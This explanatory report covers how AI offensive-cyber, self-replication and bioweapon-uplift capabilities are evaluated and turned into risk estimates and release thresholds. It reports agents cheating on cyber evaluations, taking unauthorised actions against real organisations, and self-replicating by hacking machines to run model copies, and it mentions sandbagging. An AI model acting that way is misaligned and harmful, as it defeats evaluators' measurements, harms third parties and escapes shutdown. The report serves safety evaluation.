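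#### What the calculation leaves out

When agents in the range fail at a step, they can retry it or look for another approach until they run out of tokens. The 95.3% is therefore an estimate of how often Opus 4.6 eventually gets past a step within its token budget, which may be much higher than its success rate on a single try.

A larger token budget might also turn some unfinished runs into complete ones. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, analysed five models on this range and found that three were still making progress at 100 million tokens. The other two had levelled off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 probably because it lacked the ability to go further, and the newer Mythos Preview probably because it had already completed most of the steps.

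The calculation also doesn't show why an agent gets stuck. GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI notes that these records do not show whether such a model lacks the skill for a particular step or the ability to keep a long attack going. The distinction matters because an attacker could get past one hard step with help from a specialist or another model, but would find it harder to fix an agent that loses track of its plan.

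The Cooling Tower range tests attacks on operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. The early version of Mythos Preview failed to complete it, but AISI reports that the model got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network. Its failure therefore provided little evidence about how well it could attack operational technology.

### How well isolated scores predict complete runs

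By May 2026, the best models had almost reached the maximum score on AISI's isolated tasks. Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at the six tasks that would take a human expert eight hours or more, using at most 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GPT-5.5 always succeeded at five of them, and also at the sixth when AISI removed the token limit. Yet GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in only 30% of its runs, even with 40 times as many tokens available. Length may explain part of the gap, since the longest isolated task would take an expert 12 hours and The Last Ones would take about 20.

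Isolated tasks can also rank a model higher than a complete attack on a cyber range does. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 on isolated tasks but only matched the older Opus 4.5 on the range. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5 on isolated tasks but did worse than Sonnet 4.5 on the range. AISI treats the range results as weaker evidence than the isolated scores because it has only a few ranges.

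*CyScenarioBench*, from Irregular, a company that builds cyber evaluations, describes a similar problem. Models commonly do well at single tasks but fail when they have to put the tasks in order or recover from their own errors. Irregular concludes that tests of single tasks "underestimate operational risk", but they seem to overestimate it, because a model that can do the parts but can't join them together is less dangerous than its scores on the parts suggest.

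Isolated scores can make a model look safer than it is when they measure a skill that an attack doesn't need. For example, UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 on ExploitBench, which contains 41 real flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious result, which is making the browser run any code the attacker chooses, while the most capable models achieved it for an average of 20 flaws. Yet Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in one of ten runs. A weakly defended network can have much easier ways in than a flaw in Chrome, so a score of 0 out of 41 doesn't show that a model can't carry out a serious attack.

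### RangeBench: success by depth

AISI has only a few ranges, so one unusually hard step can affect all its results. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *RangeFactory* by generating ranges automatically. They collected known flaws in real software, had AI agents attack each one separately, and recorded what access each successful attack gave. They then combined the flaws into networks of three layers, each with one vulnerable machine. An agent has to break into one layer to reach the next.

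Building the ranges also tested what happens when sub-tasks are combined. An agent had already exploited each flaw individually, and the agent that checked the combinations had working instructions for every flaw. But when Jiang and colleagues combined flaws at random, the checking agent could complete only 4% of the attacks. Some attacks failed because one flaw let the attacker read files, but exploiting the next required running commands. Others failed because the network blocked a connection they needed.

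When the researchers chose flaws that fitted together and avoided known conflicts with the network, the success rate rose to 60%. The agent completed 89 of 200 attacks on its first attempt and another 31 after help in diagnosing what had gone wrong. Multiplying the success rates for the separate attacks would have predicted success every time. Many of the failures happened because the steps were incompatible, even though the agent had the skills it needed.

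The final benchmark, RangeBench, contains 1,148 ranges that the checking agent completed. The ranges use 287 sequences of flaws, each placed in four networks of different sizes. Jiang and colleagues gave four models one attempt at each range, with a limit of 300 turns and one hour. In the results below, the agents were told which flaws the target machines had.

| Model | Broke into the first machine | Broke into all three | Prediction if each machine were as hard as the first |
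|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 73.8% | 55.7% | 40% |
| GLM-5.2 | 62.8% | 41.2% | 25% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 57.8% | 36.2% | 19% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 44.3% | 23.5% | 9% |

Jiang and colleagues emphasise that many attacks fail after a good start. Between 24.5% and 47% of the runs that got into the first machine did not reach the end, depending on the model. An evaluator who tested only the first break-in would therefore overestimate how often these agents complete an attack.

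But cubing the success rate for the first machine would underestimate how often a model gets into all three. Kimi K3 got into the first machine 74% of the time, and into each of the next two about 87% of the time once it had reached them. The other models also did better at the later machines they reached.

This could be another case of mixed difficulty, with some ranges easy at every layer. Runs in which the model refuses or gives up early also count as failures on the first machine, so they never reach the later ones. Or the flaws on the first machine may be harder. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to test the same agents on each flaw by itself.

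### What a test gives away when it supplies the plan

Jiang and colleagues also varied how much they told the agents about the network. At the lowest level, they provided only the goal and the address of the entry point. They then added a map of the network, and finally details of the software running on each target, its known flaws and any passwords needed. They never provided instructions for exploiting the flaws.

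| Model | Address and goal | Map added | Software, flaws and passwords added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 15.4% | 20.1% | 55.7% |
| GLM-5.2 | 10.8% | 14.9% | 41.2% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 8.1% | 11.7% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 4.5% | 6.6% | 23.5% |

The map made little difference, but the remaining information more than doubled every model's success rate. From the lowest level of information to the highest, success rates rose by a larger factor for weaker models, 5.2-fold for GPT-5.6-Luna compared with 3.6-fold for Kimi K3. So telling the agent what the flaw is can make weak models look closer to strong ones than they would be in a real attack, at least when evaluators compare success rates by ratio.

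In a further set of runs, Kimi K3 was given only the address and goal, and it got into at least one machine in 46% of runs and finished the attack in 33% of those. With all the information, it got into at least one machine in 74% of runs and finished the attack in 76% of those. Knowing the flaws helped with the first break-in, but even more with the rest of the attack.

This is the best measurement so far of how much an evaluator helps an agent by dividing an attack into steps and explaining what each one involves. It probably overestimates the value of the plan alone, because the full information included passwords, which are materials rather than part of a plan, and because naming a public flaw may help a model recall an attack from its training data.

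The time limit may also exaggerate the effect, because an agent that has to find the flaws itself has less time left to use them. Even when given all the information, Kimi K3 succeeded less often in larger networks, with its success rate falling from 61% in networks with about 7 visible machines to 50% in networks with about 50. Its median run in the largest networks took 57 minutes, close to the one-hour limit, so some of those attacks might have succeeded with more time.

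How much information a test should give the agent depends on who is attacking. The 15.4% figure is more relevant for an agent that someone gives a company's address and leaves to work alone. If a skilled person has already scanned the network and identified the flaws, the agent's chance of finishing is closer to 55.7%.

### Simulated networks and real ones

A complete run on a range is still a proxy task. The Last Ones has a built-in route to the goal, while a real network may not have one that the agent can use. The range also has no security staff and no software that detects or blocks attacks, and agents face no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access.

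Defenders could make a large difference because a long attack gives them many chances to stop it. If an agent would always finish The Last Ones without interference, defenders with a 2% chance of stopping it at each step would reduce its completion rate to 52%. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), a benchmark that includes networks resembling those of real companies, found that agents left warning signs when they faced defences. It also found that agents' results varied a lot between runs and that they struggled with long sequences of steps after the first break-in. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* recommends that evaluators add active defenders to their tests.

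Real networks can also be easier to attack than test ranges in some ways. RAND saw one model build on the progress a different model had made in an earlier attack, which saved it time and money. If a company only partly cleans up after an intrusion, the next agent may be able to skip several steps that a freshly restored range would require.

Some successes may not reflect the skills evaluators wanted to measure. In July 2026, AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. If an agent reaches the goal through a mistake in the test, the run counts as a success even though the same method wouldn't work on a real network.

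Agents may also act outside the simulation. When AISI ran seven models 122 times on two ranges, agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AI agents broke into real organisations in 2026, and Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* describes an intrusion that a group of them carried out from start to finish over several days.

### Self-replication

An AI model self-replicates when it copies itself to another computer and starts running there without human help. Researchers worry about this because people might be unable to shut down a model that can keep making copies. To replicate, a model needs a computer to run on, a copy of its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and the software that lets it act as an agent.

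RepliBench, which the AI Security Institute (AISI) introduced in 2025, tests the parts of self-replication separately. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* says that the five best models in the third quarter of 2025 did best at early stages, such as obtaining money and computing power, and struggled to copy themselves onto the computers and keep their access. AISI also reports that success rates across its self-replication tests rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025, though it had seen no evidence of models trying to replicate without being told to.

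The 60% average is hard to interpret because success rates differ so much between stages. Two early stages at 90% and two later ones at 30% would also average 60%, but their product is only 7%. AISI warns that even a perfect score would not necessarily mean a model could replicate itself, because the tests use controlled, simplified environments.

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, May 2026) demonstrated a complete run. An agent had to find and exploit a flaw in a web application, steal login details, and use them to start a working copy of a model on the machine it had broken into. The tests covered four types of flaw.

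| Model acting as the agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 6% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 6–19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 33% |
| GPT-5.4 | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 81% |

Anthropic released Opus 4 and Opus 4.6 only nine months apart. Smaller improvements in each skill could explain the rise from 6% to 81% in successful complete runs. If a run consisted of three equally hard, independent stages, the success rate per stage would have risen from about 39% to 93%, a 2.4-fold improvement compared with 13.5-fold for complete runs.

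The 81% is Opus 4.6's success rate at copying the weights of a Qwen model, which anyone can download, rather than its own. To copy itself, Opus 4.6 would first have to steal its weights from Anthropic, a step the experiment left out. The Qwen models did copy themselves, so their lower rates are the relevant ones for self-replication.

The agents also took a different route from the one RepliBench emphasises. They got computing power by breaking into a machine, so they didn't need money or a cloud account. A model that failed RepliBench's tests of obtaining money could still replicate this way. To rule out self-replication, an evaluator would have to show that the model couldn't use either route.

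Air and colleagues found that a new copy could attack another machine and make further copies. Whether the number of copies grows depends on how many machines each one can attack. With a 33% success rate, a copy that attacks one machine makes a third of a copy on average, so the copying soon stops. A copy that attacks four machines makes 1.3 on average, so the number tends to grow. With a 6% success rate, each copy would have to attack at least 17 machines for the number to grow. A success rate that looks low for a single run could therefore be enough for a model to spread if it can keep trying.

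This calculation assumes that every target has a flaw the agent can exploit and hardware powerful enough to run the model, and that nobody removes the copies before they attack other machines. Air and colleagues ran Qwen3.6-27B on a single A100, a data-centre processor that most ordinary computers don't have. The success rates measure how often an agent takes over a suitable machine, but not how often it would find one.

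## From sub-task scores to risk estimates and release decisions

Harm depends on how many people attack, how often they try and how much damage a successful attack does, as well as on the success rate. AI developers rarely have measurements of the first three when they decide whether to release a model, so someone has to estimate them.

### SaferAI's models of cyber attacks

SaferAI, a research organisation that works on AI risk management, published one of the first attempts to do this in December 2025. Murray and colleagues estimated the yearly damage from each of their nine attack scenarios as follows:

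number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

Because the factors multiply, small changes can have a large combined effect. If AI raised each factor by 20%, expected damage would roughly double, although a test of success rates alone would show only a 1.2-fold uplift.

The scenarios range from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. In each one, the researchers included only the ATT&CK tactics whose failure would stop the attack. They also allowed for attackers who can carry out a tactic in more than one way. Suppose two techniques each work 30% of the time, independently. An attacker who needs both to work succeeds 9% of the time. An attacker who needs only one to work succeeds 51% of the time if they can try both, and 30% if they can try only one.

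For the baseline, Murray and colleagues used reports from police forces, government agencies and security companies, which mostly covered years before attackers used AI widely. To estimate how AI would change each factor, they used Cybench and BountyBench, a set of 40 real software flaws for which companies had offered rewards. They ranked the tasks in each benchmark by difficulty, and experts estimated how likely an attacker would be to succeed at a step with help from an AI that could solve a given task and all the easier ones.

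Nine cyber security experts did this for one scenario, a ransomware attack on a small company. Each expert made 50 estimates, one for each of ten factors at each of five levels of difficulty. For each estimate, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two. They then discussed their reasons online and made all the estimates again. Murray and colleagues considered this too slow to repeat for the other eight scenarios, so they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different experts, and one human expert checked its figures for implausible values.

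They combined the estimates in a Bayesian network, a diagram of how uncertain quantities depend on one another, with a probability distribution for each. A Monte Carlo simulation then drew a value for every quantity and multiplied the values together, many times over, to get a range of possible damage. Each draw used only one expert's estimates, so that one person's consistently high estimates stayed together.

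#### What the models found

With the best AI available in October 2025, estimated damage was higher than the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios, and the increase was largest for phishing. Estimated damage was higher still for a hypothetical AI that could solve every task in both benchmarks. No single factor accounted for most of the increase across the scenarios.

Estimated damage fell in the other two scenarios, espionage by states and ransomware attacks on large companies. Claude's explanation was that current AI tools might slow skilled attackers down or mislead them. But Murray and colleagues also found that Claude often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than those in the baseline, which can lower an average by leaving out rare, very costly attacks. If 95% of attacks cost $1 million and 5% cost $100 million, the average is about $6 million. A narrow range around $1 million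 would cut that average by about five-sixths without predicting any change in the typical attack.

The finding of uplift in seven of nine scenarios is weak evidence because human experts estimated only one of them. In that scenario, Claude's estimates of success probabilities were within 6% of the experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. As a result, the experts' figures implied a much larger increase in total damage, in some cases more than ten times as large. Sub-task tests are most relevant to the success probabilities, so better tests would not have removed most of this disagreement.

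The human experts also disagreed much more about quantities than about probabilities, partly because a probability can't exceed 100%. Some seemed unaware of how unusual their views were. If experts know when they are less certain, they should give wider ranges for estimates that are further from the group average. The correlation between range width and distance from the average had a mean of 0.38 across experts, and for one expert it was only 0.08. Another expert gave the same estimate whether the AI could solve easy tasks or very hard ones.

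#### Dependence and partial success

The models allow for some dependence between steps, because experts estimated the chance of success at each step for an attacker who had succeeded at the previous one. Multiplying these estimates gives the correct result if the experts imagined someone who had passed all the earlier steps. If they considered only the previous step, their estimates could be too low. In the earlier example of a group with a few skilled people, the success rates at the three steps, among those who had passed all earlier steps, were 18%, 50% and 82%, so 7.4% of people completed all three. Among everyone who passed step 2, including those who had failed step 1, only 50% would pass step 3. Using 50% instead of 82% for step 3 would lower the estimate for completing all three steps to 4.5%.

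The models do not allow for partial success. An attacker who breaks in but leaves evidence behind counts as fully succeeding at that step, even though the evidence may make later detection more likely. Murray and colleagues also left out any improvement in defences.

The biggest problem is that nobody has data linking benchmark scores to success in real attacks. Murray and colleagues acknowledge this and advise against using their exact figures to make decisions. A workshop of 22 experts, which Murray helped to write up, reached similar conclusions. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that benchmarks are most useful for showing that a capability exists, not how likely anyone is to use it or with what consequences. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) recommends calling a benchmark result an observed frequency instead of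 a probability.

Researchers could in principle compare the models' predictions with past attacks, but Jackson and colleagues note that sources differ widely on how much damage those attacks did. The comparison will also get harder as more attackers use AI, leaving fewer recent attacks without AI to serve as a baseline.

There is still a good argument for publishing numbers. Murray and colleagues point out in their methods paper that a prediction of ten times more damage can be proved wrong, whereas a prediction of "significantly" more damage is hard to test. Numbers also let critics identify the estimate they disagree with. But the benchmarks behind them go out of date. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best models solved about 93% of Cybench by July 2026. Estimates based on Cybench can therefore hardly rise further, even if models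 become much better at attacks.

### Forecasts of outbreak risk

In biology, Parry and colleagues asked people to estimate harm directly from laboratory results. The 77 forecasters who predicted the outcome of the trial by Hong and colleagues also estimated the risk that people would cause, deliberately or by accident, a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion in damage. The median forecast was 0.3%, but the middle half of the forecasts ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range.

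Three months later, 65 of them answered again, now knowing that models had not significantly helped novices complete the core tasks. Twenty-six lowered their forecast, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median forecast fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

The forecasters also considered imaginary results from a repeat of the trial in 2026 with newer models:

| Imagined success rate at the core tasks | Median forecast of outbreak risk |
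|---|---|
| 5%, with no large uplift | 0.3% |
| 25% with models, 5% without | 0.7% |
| 50% | 1.3% |

A fivefold uplift in the laboratory would therefore slightly more than double the forecast risk, from 0.3% to 0.7%. The three medians lie close to a straight line, which starts at about 0.2% and rises by about 0.02 percentage points for each additional 1% of novices who succeed. Forecasters may attribute most of the present risk to things that novices' skills don't affect, such as laboratory accidents and trained attackers. However, these are group medians, and individual forecasters may have reasoned quite differently.

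These forecasts are judgements about what a laboratory result means. The trial could not validate them because it measured how many novices finished three tasks, but not how many people want to cause an outbreak or how many of them would succeed. Events in 2028 will not validate them either, because a year without such an outbreak has a probability of 99.8% if the risk is 0.2%, and 99.7% if it is 0.3%.

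Forecasts were closer together in the second survey, but the forecasters had seen one another's answers by then, so the agreement is not independent confirmation. The 15 people who had best predicted the trial gave lower estimates of outbreak risk, with a median of 0.18% before the results and 0.10% after. Their record is a reason to take their views on laboratory skills seriously, but predicting outbreaks also requires knowledge of attackers and epidemics.

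The exercise is more useful for deciding in advance how to respond to future trials. It shows that informed people would treat a 25% success rate as a substantial increase in risk, and they said so before anyone had a reason to explain such a result away.

### The inability argument

A developer doesn't need to estimate harm if it can show that a model is unable to contribute to it. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) presents this reasoning, called the inability argument, as part of a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system's risk is acceptable.

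In their example, the developer has to show that a model can't help someone without technical expertise find and exploit flaws in the computers that run critical infrastructure. The developer begins with the easiest harmful scenarios, because a model that can't help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones. It then chooses two sets of capture-the-flag exercises as proxy tasks, one for finding flaws and one for exploiting them. It sets the pass mark by measuring how well non-experts and trainee security specialists do with only internet search. If the model can't raise a non-expert to the level of a trainee on either set, the developer concludes that this scenario is not a concern.

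A low score supports this conclusion only if real attackers need the skill, the proxy task is no harder than the real one, and evaluators got the model's best performance. Goemans and colleagues recommend that evaluators keep improving the prompts, tools and extra training until further effort brings little gain. Even then, a government might have better training data than the evaluators. A model could also deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging.

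Goemans and colleagues list other ways the argument could fail. Developers have a commercial incentive to choose tasks their model does badly on. Scores on separate sets of tasks may also not show what a model can do when it combines skills. New kinds of attack may not resemble any scenario on the list, so the template relies on monitoring after release to catch them.

How much a failed test should lower a risk estimate depends on elicitation. Suppose evaluators think there is a 30% chance that a model could enable an attack. They give it an easy test that 98% of dangerous models and 80% of harmless models would pass. If the model fails, the chance that it is dangerous drops to about 4%. But if poor prompting raises the failure rate of dangerous models to 20%, the same as for harmless ones, a failure leaves the estimate at 30%.

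If the model passes the easy test when evaluators elicit its abilities well, the chance that it is dangerous rises only from 30% to 34%. The developer can no longer use the test to argue that the model is safe, but the result is very weak evidence that it is dangerous. The developer can look for a harder test or change its argument. Goemans and colleagues describe two alternative arguments. A control argument claims that the safeguards prevent the model from doing harm, and a trustworthiness argument claims that the model would behave well even though it could do harm.

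The control argument is usually the relevant one for misuse by people. It requires evidence about the safeguards, such as how often users get round a model's refusals or whether monitoring detects those users. Sub-task scores can help identify what the safeguards must prevent, but they can't show that the safeguards work.

### When precaution replaces proof

Anterola and colleagues compared the safety frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and decisions made up to April 2026. Each framework has a lower biological threshold, which triggers stronger protections.

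| Developer | What a model must do to cross the lower threshold | Decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to make and use chemical or biological weapons | Treated Claude Opus 4 as over the threshold as a precaution in May 2025, and kept this position for Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview |
| OpenAI | Give novices meaningful help to create known biological or chemical threats | Treated GPT-5 as over the threshold as a precaution in 2025, and GPT-5.5 likewise in April 2026 |
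| Google DeepMind | Give people with low to medium resources enough uplift to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale | Judged Gemini 3 Pro to be below the threshold in November 2025 |

OpenAI said it lacked definitive evidence that GPT-5 met the definition, but the model had scored at the top of the scale on written questions about all five stages of making a biological threat. As with Opus 4, partial results removed a reason to think the model was safe, and the developer added protections without proof that it was dangerous.

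Adding stronger protections as a precaution can be sensible. If they would cost a tenth as much as the harm they would prevent from a dangerous model, they are worth having when the chance that the model is dangerous is above 10%. But a precautionary decision doesn't show how dangerous the model is or whether the protections are strong enough.

Anterola and colleagues report that in Anthropic's trials of written protocols, people scored 1.82 times as high with Opus 4 as without a model, and 1.97 times as high with Opus 4.5. The Opus 4.5 result was just short of a threshold of 2 that Anthropic had set in advance. Anthropic then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The trials were small and Anthropic gave no confidence intervals, so the differences may be due to chance.

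These figures are ratios of scores, not success rates. A ratio of 1.97 could mean that a model raised the average score from 20% to 39%, with perhaps none of the protocols working, or from 45% to 89%. If people without a model averaged more than 50%, a ratio of 2 would be impossible. Epoch AI found the same kind of problem in Anthropic's earlier threshold of 125%.

The thresholds are hard to apply even with good data. Anthropic wrote in its document on Opus 4.7 that it is hard to be confident whether a model crosses the lower threshold. It also said that its higher threshold, for novel weapons, might already apply to many models if read literally, and that it would probably revise the wording. Its framework now calls for a compelling argument that the model does not significantly increase the chance of catastrophe, and no longer specifies in advance which tests decide the matter.

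OpenAI's definition compares a model with the tools available in 2021. Because this baseline is fixed, a new model can count as giving a lot of uplift even if it adds nothing to what last year's models could do. This keeps a series of small increases from being overlooked because each one looks harmless, but it measures the combined effect of several years of AI rather than the effect of one release.

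#### Different responses to similar cyber results

In cyber security, OpenAI's "High" threshold covers models that can automate complete attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automatically find and exploit important flaws. OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as High in April 2026 and restricted access to some of the model's abilities through a vetting programme. Its published results include two complete runs out of ten on The Last Ones, one fewer than AISI reported.

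Mythos Preview completed six of ten runs, but Anthropic's framework had no cyber threshold. Anthropic had put off setting one in an earlier version of the framework, then dropped the cyber category in version 3.0, in February 2026. That left any restrictions on the model's cyber abilities to Anthropic's discretion.

Google DeepMind defines its cyber threshold by the additional harm that attackers would cause. This definition is closer to what people care about, but to apply it the company has to estimate how many attackers there are and how much damage they do, as SaferAI did. OpenAI's definition is easier to test, but it does not indicate how much harm a model would cause.

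### A common threshold

Anterola and colleagues propose a minimum cyber threshold for all developers. A model would need stronger safeguards once it could complete The Last Ones, a test that covers a complete attack, within 100 million tokens at a rate distinguishable from zero. Because the test covers the whole attack, developers would not have to combine scores from separate steps.

The proposed rule requires the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero, so that one lucky run doesn't decide the result. But the chosen method puts the lower end above zero whenever a model succeeds at least once. For one success in ten runs, it is about 0.25%. A model with a true success rate of 5% would therefore cross the threshold in about 40% of ten-run tests. Requiring the lower end to be above 5% would take three successes in ten. GPT-5.5 would cross that stricter threshold on AISI's results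 but not on OpenAI's, so ten runs are probably too few for either rule.

To show why the threshold matters, Anterola and colleagues also estimated that public access to a model like Mythos Preview could add about $68 billion a year to the damage from cyber crime. They describe this figure as an illustration. It depends on their assumptions and on an estimate of total cyber crime that could be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and it leaves out the ways AI helps defenders. About 73% of the total comes from common crimes such as phishing, which The Last Ones does not test.

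They could not set a similar threshold for biology because they found no test that is still hard for models, that other groups have validated and that covers the whole activity. They say a future threshold should require a large estimated uplift at the stages that hold people back, such as acquiring materials. Because of the 1/p limit, higher scores on planning and design would not be enough.

### Calibrating cheap tests with regular trials

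Luca Righetti of METR, who helped run the trial by Hong and colleagues, proposes laboratory trials about twice a year, as does Epoch AI. Developers would still test each new model with question sets, and the trials would show how well scores on those sets predict what people can do.

Two trials a year would cost $3.8 million if each cost as much as the first, while evaluators can reuse a question set once they have paid for it. But Righetti argues that most question sets lose much of their value within months, when models overtake experts, so the difference in yearly cost is smaller than it seems. AI companies could share the cost of the trials, or government institutes could run them.

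The proposal works best when a developer can reverse its decision. If a trial finds more uplift than expected, a company can tighten the safeguards on a model that runs on its own computers, but not on one that people have already downloaded. Righetti also excludes cases where a few months of higher risk would be intolerable. Developers would need to build safeguards before a trial showed they were necessary, because filters for hazardous requests take months to develop.

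Regular trials would provide calibration data slowly, with only four results after two years. In the first trial, the confidence interval for the risk ratio ran from 0.24 to 2.62, and four results that imprecise could not show whether uplift rises with benchmark scores. A trial with about 500 people would have a good chance of detecting a doubling of the completion rate. It would cost about $6 million if every cost rose in proportion to the number of participants, but it should cost less because most costs are fixed.

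Researchers could learn more from each trial by giving each group a different model and choosing models with very different benchmark scores, including some older ones. They could then compare the models in the same laboratory, with similar people and tasks. Each group would still need enough participants, which limits how many models a trial can include.

The results would apply to novices doing similar work. Righetti expects trials with teams of experts to be much harder, because experts are harder to recruit and success at new research is harder to define. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) warns that uplift trials increasingly influence release decisions, although their results depend on who takes part, how long they have and which tasks they do. Righetti says nobody yet knows whether trials overestimate or underestimate the effect of AI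 outside the laboratory.

### Testing the joins between steps

Researchers could test the transitions between steps directly to learn why a prediction failed, which better calibration would not show. For example, to find out how often people who pass step 1 also pass step 2, they could first test everyone on step 2 with good materials. They could then have the people who had passed step 1 repeat step 2, with a randomly chosen half given good materials again and the rest using whatever they had made themselves. Using different versions of step 2 would limit the effect of practice.

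| Who attempts step 2 | Materials | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Supplied | 50% |
| People who passed step 1 | Supplied | 80% |
| People who passed step 1 | Their own | 60% |

In this example, the rise from 50% to 80% is mostly because people who pass step 1 are more capable. The fall from 80% to 60% is the effect of using their own materials. A test of everyone with supplied materials would miss both effects, and its result would be 10 percentage points too low. In another activity the two effects might cancel out, and the separate tests would then give the right answer by coincidence.

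Researchers would need about 80 attempts with each kind of material to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the success rate from 80% to 60%. They could get these from AI agents in a simulated network by running the same step 160 times from different starting points. A laboratory study would need more novices who succeeded than the largest trial had for any task except pipetting and cell culture.
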